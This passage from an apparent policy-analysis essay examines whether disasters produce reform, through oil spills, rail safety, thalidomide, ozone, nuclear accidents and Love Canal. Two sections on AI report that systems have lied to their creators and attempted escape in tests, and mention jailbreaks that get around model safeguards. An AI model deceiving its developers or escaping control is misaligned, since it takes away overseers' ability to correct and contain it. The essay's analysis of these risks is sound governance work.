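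The main dispute over the new bill is whether a single national standard should replace state privacy laws. Supporters want it to, and they count 22 such state laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Critics say the federal standard would weaken stricter state protections. Much the same question deadlocked oil spill legislation until the Exxon Valdez spill, but the Equifax breach did not end the deadlock over privacy law.

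One likely reason is that the theft of Social Security numbers causes no visible damage. Birkland similarly concluded that Three Mile Island, whose effects were intangible, had less concrete results than the Alaskan spill. The harm from the breach was also spread across the whole country, and a victim of identity theft usually can't tell which of many breaches was responsible.

The Equifax breach is an imperfect test, however, because privacy bills deal largely with what companies may collect and do with data, whereas Equifax failed to keep its data secure. Congress also did act where the remedy was cheap and narrow, by making credit freezes free.

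### Narrative numbing

Some researchers think that the public's response to disasters has weakened. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a recent study of hurricanes, proposes that the pandemic brought so much information, misinformation and political polarization that later disasters, and the stories people tell about them, attract less attention than they would have before. The researchers compared six hurricanes from before COVID-19, six from during it and six from after it, using Google Trends to follow public interest in each over a year. Interest was significantly lower for the hurricanes during the pandemic, and it was still lower for those that came afterward.

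If this holds for other disasters, advocates of reform now have less time than they did in 1989. But six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in strength and where they land. Google Trends measures a topic's share of Google searches, so it would show a decline if people started following storms on social media instead. The pandemic is only one of several things that changed between the earliest storms and the latest. The study also measured attention, which did not guarantee reform even during COVID-19.

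A disaster can also use up money needed for reform. *Defocusing disasters?*, by Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, presents a theoretical model in which a climate disaster makes people more willing to pay for measures against climate change, but also destroys output and forces the government to spend on rebuilding. Under some conditions, the lost output and rebuilding costs outweigh the greater willingness to pay, and a more extreme disaster makes such measures less likely.

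### AI warning signs as old news

Yudkowsky and Soares think that warnings about AI may fail even earlier. They recall on If Anyone Builds It that people around 2010 sometimes argued the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. By August 2025 researchers had seen AI systems do both in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug."

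They attribute this to how gradual the change has been. Early escape attempts happened in a small fraction of trials, in contrived laboratory scenarios, and perhaps the system was only role-playing. Developers also have an incentive to downplay such results. A slightly more competent attempt then differs little from one people have already dismissed, so it is not news either, and this can continue until an attempt succeeds. They call this the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said publicly in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient.

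In Downs's cycle, the public becomes alarmed about a problem and then loses interest. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the public might never become alarmed about AI. They also doubt that a medium-sized disaster will change this, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

Their evidence is better for laboratory findings than for accidents. Most of the warning signs they list came from tests in which nobody got hurt, and few reached the public as a single sudden event. Indifference to these signs is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to an AI system that visibly harmed a particular town or hospital.

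Repeated disasters do not always lead to indifference, either. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that every plane crash leads to an exhaustive investigation, although crashes are nothing new. These investigations do not depend on continued public interest, because it is somebody's job to study each crash. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that crash investigators can usually find the cause, while nobody can yet do a comparable analysis of what went wrong inside an AI model.

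### Whether a failed bill is wasted

Defenders of disaster-driven reform can reply that the skeptics give up too soon. A failed bill leaves a text, a list of objections and a fairly good idea of who will vote for it. One sponsor's office called the 2026 rail bill "nearly identical" to the 2023 version, according to Safety+Health's *Bipartisan Railway Safety Act reintroduced in the Senate* (2026). Oil spill legislation had failed for a decade by 1985, but it passed five years later with no votes against it.

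This reply can be used to excuse any failure, since there might always be another disaster. Both sides expect a bill to stall in the quiet years between accidents, so a stall doesn't show which side is right. They disagree about what happens after the next serious derailment. If the failed bill was useful preparation, Congress should pass something close to the existing text within a year or so, despite the objections that stopped it before. If attention simply fades, Congress will hold another round of hearings and the bill will stall in the same place.

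There is already a little evidence on this. By August 2023 rail unions had counted more than 60 high-profile derailments since East Palestine, and none led to progress on the bill. But none was nearly as famous as East Palestine, so this is a weak test. A better one would track every bill that failed after a disaster, for perhaps fifteen years each, and count how many passed after a later disaster, passed without one, or never passed. Oil spill law took about that long to pass, but it is a single case.

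The revival of the rail bill in 2026 is weak evidence for either side. It came from the president's endorsement and a transportation law that was about to expire, without a new disaster. The 54 committee members who voted for the package were voting on $580 billion of highway and other spending as well as on train crews. Downs allowed for something like this when he wrote that parts of an old issue can become attached to a newer one. If the rail provisions pass in 2027 without another derailment, the expiring highway law will be a large part of the reason.

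## The view that disasters release only what was prepared beforehand

Kingdon would probably not have been surprised that a rail safety bill was revived because a highway law was about to expire. He thought people usually work out proposals before anyone in power wants them, then attach them to whatever opportunity comes along, such as a disaster. His followers accept that disasters can lead to reform, but they expect the reform to consist mostly of what somebody had already drafted.

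### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon started from a 1972 theory of how organizations make decisions, developed by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen. They called it the garbage can model because people toss in problems and solutions as they come up, and the decision depends on what happens to be there. They wrote of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer," a phrase that Brookings quotes. Kingdon applied the model to the US government and sorted its contents into three streams, which he thought run at the same time and largely independently. Political scientists call the result the multiple streams framework.

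One of Kingdon's streams consists of problems. Officials notice a bad condition when a statistic gets worse, a focusing event happens, or they hear that an existing program is failing. Many bad conditions never become problems in Kingdon's sense because nobody persuades officials that government should deal with them.

Proposals develop separately, among civil servants, congressional staff, academics and interest group analysts. Kingdon compared the ideas circulating among these specialists to a "policy primeval soup" (quoted in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*). Most of the ideas are dropped. According to Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *From policy theory to application*, those that remain must be technically feasible, fit the specialists' values, have a tolerable cost and stand some chance of being accepted by decision-makers. Developing a proposal that meets these conditions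 can take years.

The remaining stream is politics, which covers who holds office, what interest groups are campaigning for, and what politicians believe the public wants. It can change overnight, for example after an election, while the problems and proposals stay the same.

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. A disaster or a change of government can open one. Herweg and colleagues add that a disaster opens a window only if politicians think the issue matters, which is much more likely if they could lose the next election by ignoring it. A policy entrepreneur then has to join the streams by convincing officials that a particular proposal would solve the problem. Kingdon, as quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, wrote that such people "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand."

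The Oil Pollution Act is a good example. The Exxon Valdez spill made oil pollution an urgent problem, proposals for a single liability law had been around since the mid-1970s, and a sponsor of the legislation had just become Senate majority leader. Without the earlier proposals, Congress would have had to work out state liability, double hulls and a cleanup fund from scratch while the public was still angry.

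### What the framework predicts

Herweg and colleagues reduce the framework to one hypothesis, that an issue is more likely to rise on the agenda if a window opens, all three streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. This claim is modest because it concerns the agenda, not whether a bill passes or how long the law lasts. It is also only about likelihood, so a single case cannot refute it.

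A bolder prediction, which extends the idea to adoption, is that a disaster in a field where nobody has a workable proposal should produce little policy change, or produce it late. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows for major change close before anyone can use them, because attention moves to another problem before officials can consider options from scratch. The six years between the Seveso accident and the first European directive fit this prediction, although officials kept working after the window had presumably closed.

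The other prediction is that a law passed after a disaster will resemble older proposals more than it reflects the disaster's lessons. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, Congress acted on aviation security with unusual speed, but *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement, 2015) cites Birkland's finding that many of the ideas were already "on the shelf." Policymakers had debated them after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 in 1996.

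The framework can be used to explain almost any outcome afterward, because people can judge whether the streams were ready by whether the bill passed. The East Palestine derailment exposed a dramatic problem, and within about a month there was a detailed bill, the Railway Safety Act, with a senator from each party working hard for it. Politics was also ready by the standard of Herweg and colleagues, who require only an influential politician willing to assemble a majority. The bill reached the agenda, as they would predict, but fell two votes short in the Senate. Anyone could now say that politics was not ready after all, but if two more senators had supported the bill, the same person could have called it a textbook case of the three streams joining.

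Cairney and Zahariadis warn that the framework can serve as a "deus ex machina" in after-the-fact explanations. The obvious remedy is to study windows that closed without policy change, and to judge whether each stream was ready without looking at the result. Herweg and colleagues found few such studies. One of them examined six windows for privatizing British Rail between 1974 and 1992, before the 1993 privatization, and found that much depended on the entrepreneurs' position and strategy.

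This shortage exists despite wide interest in the framework. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, found 334 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it. But if most of them explain a reform that happened, we can't use them to estimate how often a prepared proposal and a disaster together are enough to produce reform.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

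Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve it at the time, because medical officer Frances Kelsey found the safety data inadequate. But American law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for testing. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the company seeking approval had distributed over 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Seventeen women who took the drug while pregnant later reported having deformed infants.

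Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 for a different reason. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), he believed that patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising misled them. The bill he introduced in April 1961 would have weakened drug patents to bring prices down. It also covered advertising and whether drugs worked.

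By the following spring, a Senate subcommittee had removed most of the patent provisions. President Kennedy supported the remaining bill, with some changes, in his *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing* that April. But James Eastland, who chaired the full committee, and his conservative colleagues could still block the bill, so administration officials negotiated with the conservatives' staff and a drug industry lawyer without telling Kefauver. When twelve weakening amendments appeared in June, Kefauver went to the Senate floor and denounced the "secret meeting".

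In July 1962 Kefauver himself alerted the press to thalidomide to revive his bill, rather than just waiting for an opportunity. The drug's German maker had withdrawn it the previous November, but most Americans had not realized how close the disaster had come to them. In a column, Eleanor Roosevelt described a newspaper cartoon of two senators reading about the deformed babies with Kefauver's bill in the wastebasket behind them (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers Project, 1962). On August 1, Kennedy told a press conference that the committee's version "does not go far enough," and he sent the Senate seven more amendments. The House approved the final text by 347 to 0, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress*, and Kennedy signed it on October 10.

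The table compares the main provisions with the disaster that got them passed.

| Provision | Origin | Would it have helped against thalidomide? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker patents, to lower prices | Kefauver's bill; mostly gone before the disaster | No |
| Proof that a new drug works | Kefauver's bill | No: it worked as a sedative |
| Side effects and generic names in advertising | Kefauver's bill | Hardly: it was not on sale in the United States at the time |
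| Manufacturing standards and regular inspections | The administration's substitute for Kefauver's plan to license manufacturers | No: the drug itself was harmful, however well made |
| Animal tests before human trials | Mainly a response to thalidomide | Possibly, with the right pregnant animals |
| No more automatic approval after 60 days | Part of the tightening of drug approval in the final law | Yes, if Kelsey had been less persistent |

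The provision with the largest long-term effect was unrelated to the disaster. *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* (Greene and Podolsky, 2012) describes how the law gave a "threadbare" FDA the authority to demand proof that drugs work, where previously it could demand only proof of safety. Congress left out the patent provisions, which Kefauver cared about most. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, notes that most of his measures to increase price competition were missing from the final law. Thalidomide helped the parts of the bill that the public associated with dangerous drugs, but it gave nobody a reason to change patent law.

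It is harder to say how much of the rest was new. According to the FDA, Kefauver's revised bill included provisions the agency had drafted specifically to prevent another thalidomide. But Wilbur Cohen, who ran the Kennedy administration's health legislation, recalled in a 1973 interview that his staff had already worked on the seven August amendments (National Library of Medicine, *Wilbur J. Cohen*, 1974). Both accounts may be true of different provisions, or the staff may have adapted old drafts to a new purpose.

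The disaster was probably still necessary. The historian who interviewed Cohen thought there would have been no law without it, and Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the national shock rather than Kefauver's three years of hearings. Cohen did not dispute this, but he argued that Congress could have passed a bill that did little more than condemn thalidomide, and that the earlier negotiations determined what it passed instead. He had reason to defend those negotiations, and eleven years later he remembered the amendments poorly, but most of the provisions in the table support his argument.

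### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Chemical companies lobbied against regulation for the next decade. The United States still banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the ban did little to limit other uses of CFCs or their use in other countries.

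The UN Environment Programme hosted the negotiations between governments. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but required no cuts in CFC use. Two months later British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later strengthened the protocol to phase out these chemicals, and use of ozone-depleting substances has fallen by about 98 percent since 1990.

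In Kingdon's terms, the ozone hole made the problem urgent when a forum and much of the science were already in place. Politics had also become more favorable. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. It said replacements were roughly five years away, but limits on CFCs would create a market for them. Secretary of State George Shultz supported a strong treaty, although the Reagan administration generally disliked regulation. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, acted as a policy entrepreneur and brokered compromises between governments.

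The ozone hole may have mattered less than this suggests. Before the British findings came out, governments had already adopted the Vienna Convention and planned further talks on a protocol, which they hoped to finish, and did finish, in 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators never discussed Antarctica, because scientists could not yet explain the hole. Strong evidence that CFCs were responsible came only after governments signed the protocol.

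Public alarm could have influenced governments even if their diplomats never mentioned the ozone hole. The hole's effect is easier to see in the stricter rules of 1990, when governments knew what caused it and agreed to phase out CFCs completely. A decade of preparation might have been enough to produce the original protocol without any shock.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

A study written for people who work on AI governance uses past crises to examine when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. It proposes that five conditions make such an agreement more likely.

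- A body with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists and can bring governments together.
- The cause of the event is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests point the same way.
- A workable response is available.

The first and last of these are forms of preparation, and political alignment can be too, if somebody has built support in advance. The other two depend mostly on the event, so disasters play a larger role in the study's account than they do on a strict reading of Kingdon.

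Chernobyl and Fukushima are useful to compare because they had the same severity rating but different results. The study mentions Fukushima only in passing, but its conditions are easy to apply to that case.

| | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing body | Yes: the IAEA | Yes: the IAEA, with more treaties in place |
| Clear cause | Yes: a reactor explosion | Yes: a tsunami that disabled a poorly protected plant |
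| Harm across borders | Yes: fallout over much of Europe | Little: serious contamination stayed mostly in Japan |
| Political alignment | Yes, on a duty to warn | No, on binding safety rules |
| Available response | Yes: guidelines the IAEA had already published | Partly: governments could amend an existing treaty |
| Result | Two binding conventions in five months | A nonbinding action plan |

The IAEA hosted the 1986 negotiations, and its members based the two conventions on nonbinding guidelines it had already published, on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The Soviet Union was also a member of the agency, and it might well have refused to attend a conference called by a Western government. Without the guidelines and the existing membership, the negotiations would probably have taken years.

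But the IAEA still existed in 2011, so its existence can't explain why Fukushima led to so much less. The harm was more local, and Germany's decision to close its reactors required no treaty. Governments also disagreed about what to do. A duty to warn requires almost nothing of governments until there is an accident, whereas binding standards can force owners to rebuild old plants. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to require upgrades at existing plants where reasonable. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 governments settled for a nonbinding declaration. By then they had a specific proposal and a forum in which to adopt it, but they lacked political agreement.

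Another explanation is that Fukushima left treaty writers with fewer obvious gaps to fill, because the worst one Chernobyl had exposed, the lack of any worldwide duty to warn, no longer existed. In other fields too, the first disaster may lead to the easy treaty, while later ones raise disagreements that are expensive to resolve.

### How far to trust the five conditions

The study examines four cases: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. It also covers earlier disease outbreaks as background to COVID-19. The four were chosen because they are well documented, are often cited in discussions of AI governance, and led to different amounts of cooperation. Including failures makes this a better sample than a list of famous treaties. But those discussions tend to cite dramatic cases, and nobody knows how well these four represent other cases.

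The larger problem is that the conditions came from the same cases they explain. Five conditions that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them, so many other lists of conditions would fit equally well. For example, the study attributes the lack of a treaty after Three Mile Island partly to the accident exposing no gap in international law, which is plausible but is not one of the five conditions.

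Some of the cases also fit the study's argument less neatly than it implies. The cause of the ozone hole was still uncertain when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The study counts a fund to help poorer countries among the solutions prepared in advance, but governments created that fund in 1990, three years after signing the protocol. Despite the dispute over where COVID-19 came from, members of the World Health Organization adopted a binding pandemic agreement in 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. The agreement is weak and the United States is not part of it, so the study reasonably calls the result mixed. Still, these cases suggest that a clear cause helps but is not essential.

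The study describes its conditions as overlapping and as a rough map, not a predictive model. Testing them properly would mean defining each condition in advance, then having people who do not know the outcomes apply the conditions to new cases. The study lists several candidate cases, including acid rain, the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia.

### Whether preparation matters more than the event

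Cairney (2017) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that entrepreneurs need a solution ready before an issue gets attention, because afterward it is too late to produce one. Many of Kingdon's followers would go further and say that drafting solutions and building institutions matter more than the disaster does.

This view is mostly right about what a reform contains. The idea of requiring drugs to work predated the thalidomide disaster, and the idea behind the IAEA's accident-reporting rule predated Chernobyl. The view is weaker on timing. Kefauver's bill had the president's support in April 1962 but was still in danger in July, and oil spill legislation failed for fourteen years even though plenty of people were prepared to pass it. In both cases, preparation achieved little until there was a disaster. The Montreal Protocol is the best counterexample, but its stricter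 rules also followed the discovery of the ozone hole.

People who want reform can't control when a disaster happens, but they can prepare for one, and even a weak response to an earlier accident can be a start. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. No treaty followed that accident, but after Chernobyl, operators around the world modeled their own association on the institute. The five-condition study similarly recommends using smaller AI incidents to build institutions, since AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and to try out narrow measures before a larger crisis.

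Preparing for an unknown disaster means guessing what will be useful. Cohen told the National Library of Medicine that he did this by reading the history of the 1938 drug law and asking what Congress could have enacted then that would have made a real difference by 1962. He settled on manufacturing standards, which had little to do with thalidomide, because he expected the next disaster to involve something else.

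## The view that disasters often bring the wrong reform

In Kingdon's account, people need not choose their proposals as carefully as Cohen did, so a bad proposal can also wait years for a disaster to give its supporters an opening. Some critics therefore worry less about inaction than about bad reforms. They think the reforms that follow disasters often address the wrong risk or cost more than they save. These critics consider Superfund, the toxic-site cleanup program that Grumbles and Manley traced to Love Canal, a leading example of waste. Some reforms may even increase the risk, as supporters of gun control believe happened when some US states loosened their gun laws after mass shootings.

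### Availability cascades

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. The heuristic explains why one person might worry too much about flying after a plane crash, but not why millions of people come to share the same mistaken fear. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people pass such fears to one another.

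The process usually starts with a vivid event, such as chemicals seeping into a basement. Two residents say that the neighborhood is poisoned. A third has doubts but agrees with them because she doesn't want to seem stupid or heartless. A fourth, who knows nothing about chemistry, hears three neighbors agree and concludes that they can't all be wrong. As more people join in, fewer admit to doubts, and some of the remaining skeptics start to wonder what they have missed. Activists and journalists can speed this up by keeping frightening examples in the news. Eventually officials face a nearly unanimous demand for action, and those who privately think the risk is small have good reason not to say so. Officials then adopt a policy that meets the demand, regardless of how large the risk is.

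Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal. The Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there between 1942 and 1953, then sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. After years of heavy rain and snow, the canal overflowed in 1976. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements but reported that the water was safe to drink. That summer Lois Gibbs, a local resident, began going door to door to organize protests. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families.

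In May 1980 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked federal study that reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. The EPA had not yet had other scientists review the study, and when they did, they rejected it as flawed. The same month, a group of residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress passed the Superfund law before the end of the year and had allocated $13.6 billion to the program by 1994.

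Kuran and Sunstein argued that nobody had proved the contamination posed a significant risk to anyone, and that campaigns for better diet and exercise could have saved far more lives for less money. Their claim about risk rests on the evidence available in 1999, some of it from a report written to debunk health scares. The comparison is a fair criticism of priorities, but Congress might not have spent the money on diet and exercise if it had ignored waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein also acknowledged that the EPA was drafting a cleanup law before Love Canal became national news, so officials who had studied the problem before the panic evidently thought it needed a law.

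Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, is a better example of their argument. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that it would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. After a television report, many shops and schools stopped offering apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000. Even the lowest estimate is a real risk to children, and some scientists defended the original alarm, but regulators could have withdrawn the chemical without frightening parents into throwing out apple juice.

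Kuran and Sunstein think such mistakes can outlast the panic because anyone who challenges the accepted view becomes unpopular and, acting alone, is unlikely to change policy. They suggest that cascades partly explain why some American safety rules cost about $100,000 per life saved and others over $10 million. Their remedies include outside scientific review of agencies' risk estimates, more use of cost-benefit analysis, and a public website where people can compare risks.

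### Romano on laws passed in a crisis

A frightened public usually demands that Congress do something, without saying exactly what. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that Congress then adopts whatever proposals are already available, regardless of their merit. She described this pattern in US financial regulation as an "Iron Law" in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. Congress acts during a crisis, when there is little information about what has happened, and the proposals it adopts inevitably have flaws and often fit the problem poorly. The American system of checks and balances then makes the law hard to revise or repeal.

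This view is close to Kingdon's theory, which Romano (2014) cites with approval in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*. But Kingdon's followers mostly ask whether a proposal is ready, while Romano asks whether it is any good. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at several large companies. It required independent audit committees, limited the other services that auditors could provide, and made companies certify their internal controls. Reformers had been promoting these measures for some time. Romano found little evidence in academic research that the measures improved companies' performance or reduced failed audits, and they apparently did not help financial firms withstand the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one of the audit requirements.

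Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to that crisis. The act required regulators to write 400 rules, and they had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. Romano suspects that legislators like to delegate because they can take credit if the rules work and blame the agency if they don't.

Romano's argument is persuasive about haste but weaker about ready-made proposals. A proposal's age is a poor guide to its quality, as the 1962 requirement to prove that drugs work showed. The 2007 crisis is also not a fair test of Sarbanes-Oxley, because a law against misleading accounts could work even if banks still lost fortunes on mortgages. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) identifies the scholars who dismiss such statutes as "bubble laws" as one prominent group in the field, so others share Romano's view, but it is not a consensus.

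Romano proposes an expiry date and an automatic review for every law passed in response to a financial crisis and every rule issued under it, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018). She would also let regulators waive requirements and run small experiments. In *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, Romano and Simon Levin argue that expiry dates suit finance particularly well because markets keep changing while laws passed in a crisis stay the same.

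A serious drawback of an expiry date is that the law's supporters must win again years later. If Downs and Olson are right about attention and lobbying, good laws will expire along with bad ones, as the oil spill tax repeatedly has. A mandatory review without automatic expiry would reduce this danger.

### The nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

The harm from a misguided reform is usually hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The nuclear shutdowns that followed the Fukushima accident in March 2011 are easier to study, since economists have detailed data on electricity production.

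Within months of the Fukushima accident, Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors and committed to closing the rest by 2022. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a machine learning model to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and the limits of the grid. They compared production under the closures with a scenario in which the reactors had kept running, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the nuclear power. They estimated that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from fossil fuels killed people.

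Jarvis and colleagues' 2020 working paper had estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, which is higher than the later estimate. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its death toll from that working paper, so 1,100 may be too high as well.

These deaths did not come from a large rise in coal burning. Coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, even though Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity. If the nuclear plants had stayed open, the new wind and solar power could have displaced coal. The critics' best argument is therefore that Germany should have closed its coal plants before its nuclear plants.

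The main difficulty is valuing what Germany gained, since a lower accident risk and less nuclear waste are hard to quantify, as Deschenes acknowledges in *Out of phase*. If a severe accident would cost €500 billion, and we leave waste aside, the closures would have to prevent roughly one every 60 to 170 years to justify their cost. Civilian nuclear power has had only two accidents of the highest severity, and the world has more than 400 reactors, so it is hard to believe that about ten German ones were that dangerous. Someone who thinks an accident would cost several trillion euros could still defend the closures.

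The Fukushima accident may also be only partly responsible for the harm caused by Germany's nuclear phase-out. Around 2000, the German government negotiated a plan to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later postponed the last closures into the 2030s, then returned to a version of the old plan after the accident. If a later government would have done the same without the accident, Germany would eventually have suffered much of that harm anyway.

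In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans still supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people find a nuclear accident easy to picture, especially if they remember Chernobyl, whereas nobody can easily trace a death from air pollution to a particular coal plant. This looks like the availability heuristic. It is less clear that there was a cascade, because the German movement against nuclear power dates from the 1970s.

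Japan's shutdown appears to have caused deaths in a different way. Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, which found that the loss of nuclear power raised electricity prices, leading people to use less energy and more of them to die in very cold weather. The finding depends on separating the effect of prices from the effects of everything else that changed in Japan after the disaster.

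Hot weather was dangerous too. The Japanese government asked people to save electricity, with targets that differed between regions and over time. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) used these differences to estimate the campaigns' effect on mortality. It found that deaths rose significantly, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The news site Context reported the study's estimate of 7,710 premature deaths a year, most of them among the elderly. Prices explained little of the drop in electricity use in this study, so the government's appeals seem to have mattered more.

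The estimate could be wrong because regions with stricter targets may have differed in other ways that affected people's health, including how badly the earthquake had disrupted them. Even if it is right, the closures alone did not cause these deaths. The government could have asked offices and shops to save more while urging older people to keep their air conditioning on.

Precaution can therefore be dangerous. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that a strict rule against taking risks "leads in no direction at all," because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Closing a reactor, for example, seems cautious only if one ignores the risks of whatever replaces it.

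### When an overreaction is a correction

Sunstein's point also counts against doing nothing. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a one in 200 chance of happening each year. The average cost is $5 billion a year, but there is a 78 percent chance that fifty years will pass without such a disaster. During that time, spending on prevention will have little visible benefit, and governments may cut it to almost nothing. If they start spending $8 billion a year after a disaster, that is probably too much, but it is closer to the right amount than what they spent before.

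Kuran and Sunstein accept part of this reply. They write that campaigns about risk often do good by overcoming "public torpor." They also write that a cascade can lead people to overlook a serious danger when they take one another's calm as evidence of safety.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples looks different after the September 11 attacks. In 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, killing all 230 people aboard. No evidence pointed to a bomb, but within 45 days a White House commission proposed extensive measures against terrorism, and President Clinton signed most of them into law. Kuran and Sunstein put the total cost at more than $6 billion and argued that the measures might even cause deaths by persuading some travelers to drive. In 2001, two years after their article appeared, terrorists hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people. Although the public had been wrong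 about the 1996 crash, its worry about terrorism on planes was justified. Critics can still reply that the 1996 measures failed to stop the hijackers, so even a justified fear did not produce the right precautions.

The reply works best when a government has neglected a risk and then spends too much on reducing it. It does not justify a remedy that leaves the risk in place or creates a larger one, as Germany's nuclear phase-out probably did by increasing coal pollution. It also does not settle how much useful activity a government should give up, which worries microbiologists who object to the July 2026 ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research.

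### The wrong lesson from an AI disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares apply a version of the critics' argument to AI on the If Anyone Builds It website. They most fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and think it would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to shut it down. Any disaster that humanity survives and can learn from would therefore almost certainly involve a much weaker system. People would naturally try to prevent that particular disaster from happening again, and their measures might do nothing about superintelligence.

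They imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better system for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had used a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, the companies might say that the model was too stupid to notice and that they should make models smarter. In both cases the companies would be using the disaster to argue for building more powerful AI sooner.

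A poor understanding of a disaster's cause would make the wrong reform more likely. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable wiring fault near a leaky coolant line and identified the conditions that had made it so deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can yet produce a comparable analysis of an AI system's failure. Without one, companies and politicians would have more freedom to choose the explanation that suited them.

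Their argument is strongest for measures that deal only with users. Checking customers' identities or blocking questions about viruses would do little to stop an AI system acting on its own. But a government could also respond to a terrorist attack by requiring outside tests before a model's release, stronger protection against theft, or permission to train the most powerful models. These measures could reduce the risk from stronger systems even if legislators had only terrorists in mind. The argument also assumes that there is little between a weak system that people misuse and a superintelligence that they cannot stop. An AI system of intermediate ability might cause serious harm on its own without escaping human control, and that harm would be much harder to blame on a terrorist.

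Yudkowsky and Soares recognize that a disaster can also prompt a drastic response that has little to do with its cause. After the attacks of September 11, which were organized mainly from Afghanistan, the United States also overthrew the government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to do so and saw an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough people in government had prepared for it. Romano objects to making law this way. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome the result because they think a ban is right, but people who want to build more powerful AI faster can prepare for the same disaster.

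## How often policy change follows a disaster

The Exxon Valdez spill led to reform and the East Palestine derailment to stalemate, but two cases can't show which outcome is more common. To find out, researchers have to count disasters, including those that changed nothing, and compare what followed with what would have happened anyway, which few have tried to do. The largest studies cover floods, storms, earthquakes and shootings, so their results apply only loosely to industrial and technological accidents.

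### Why famous cases give the wrong rate

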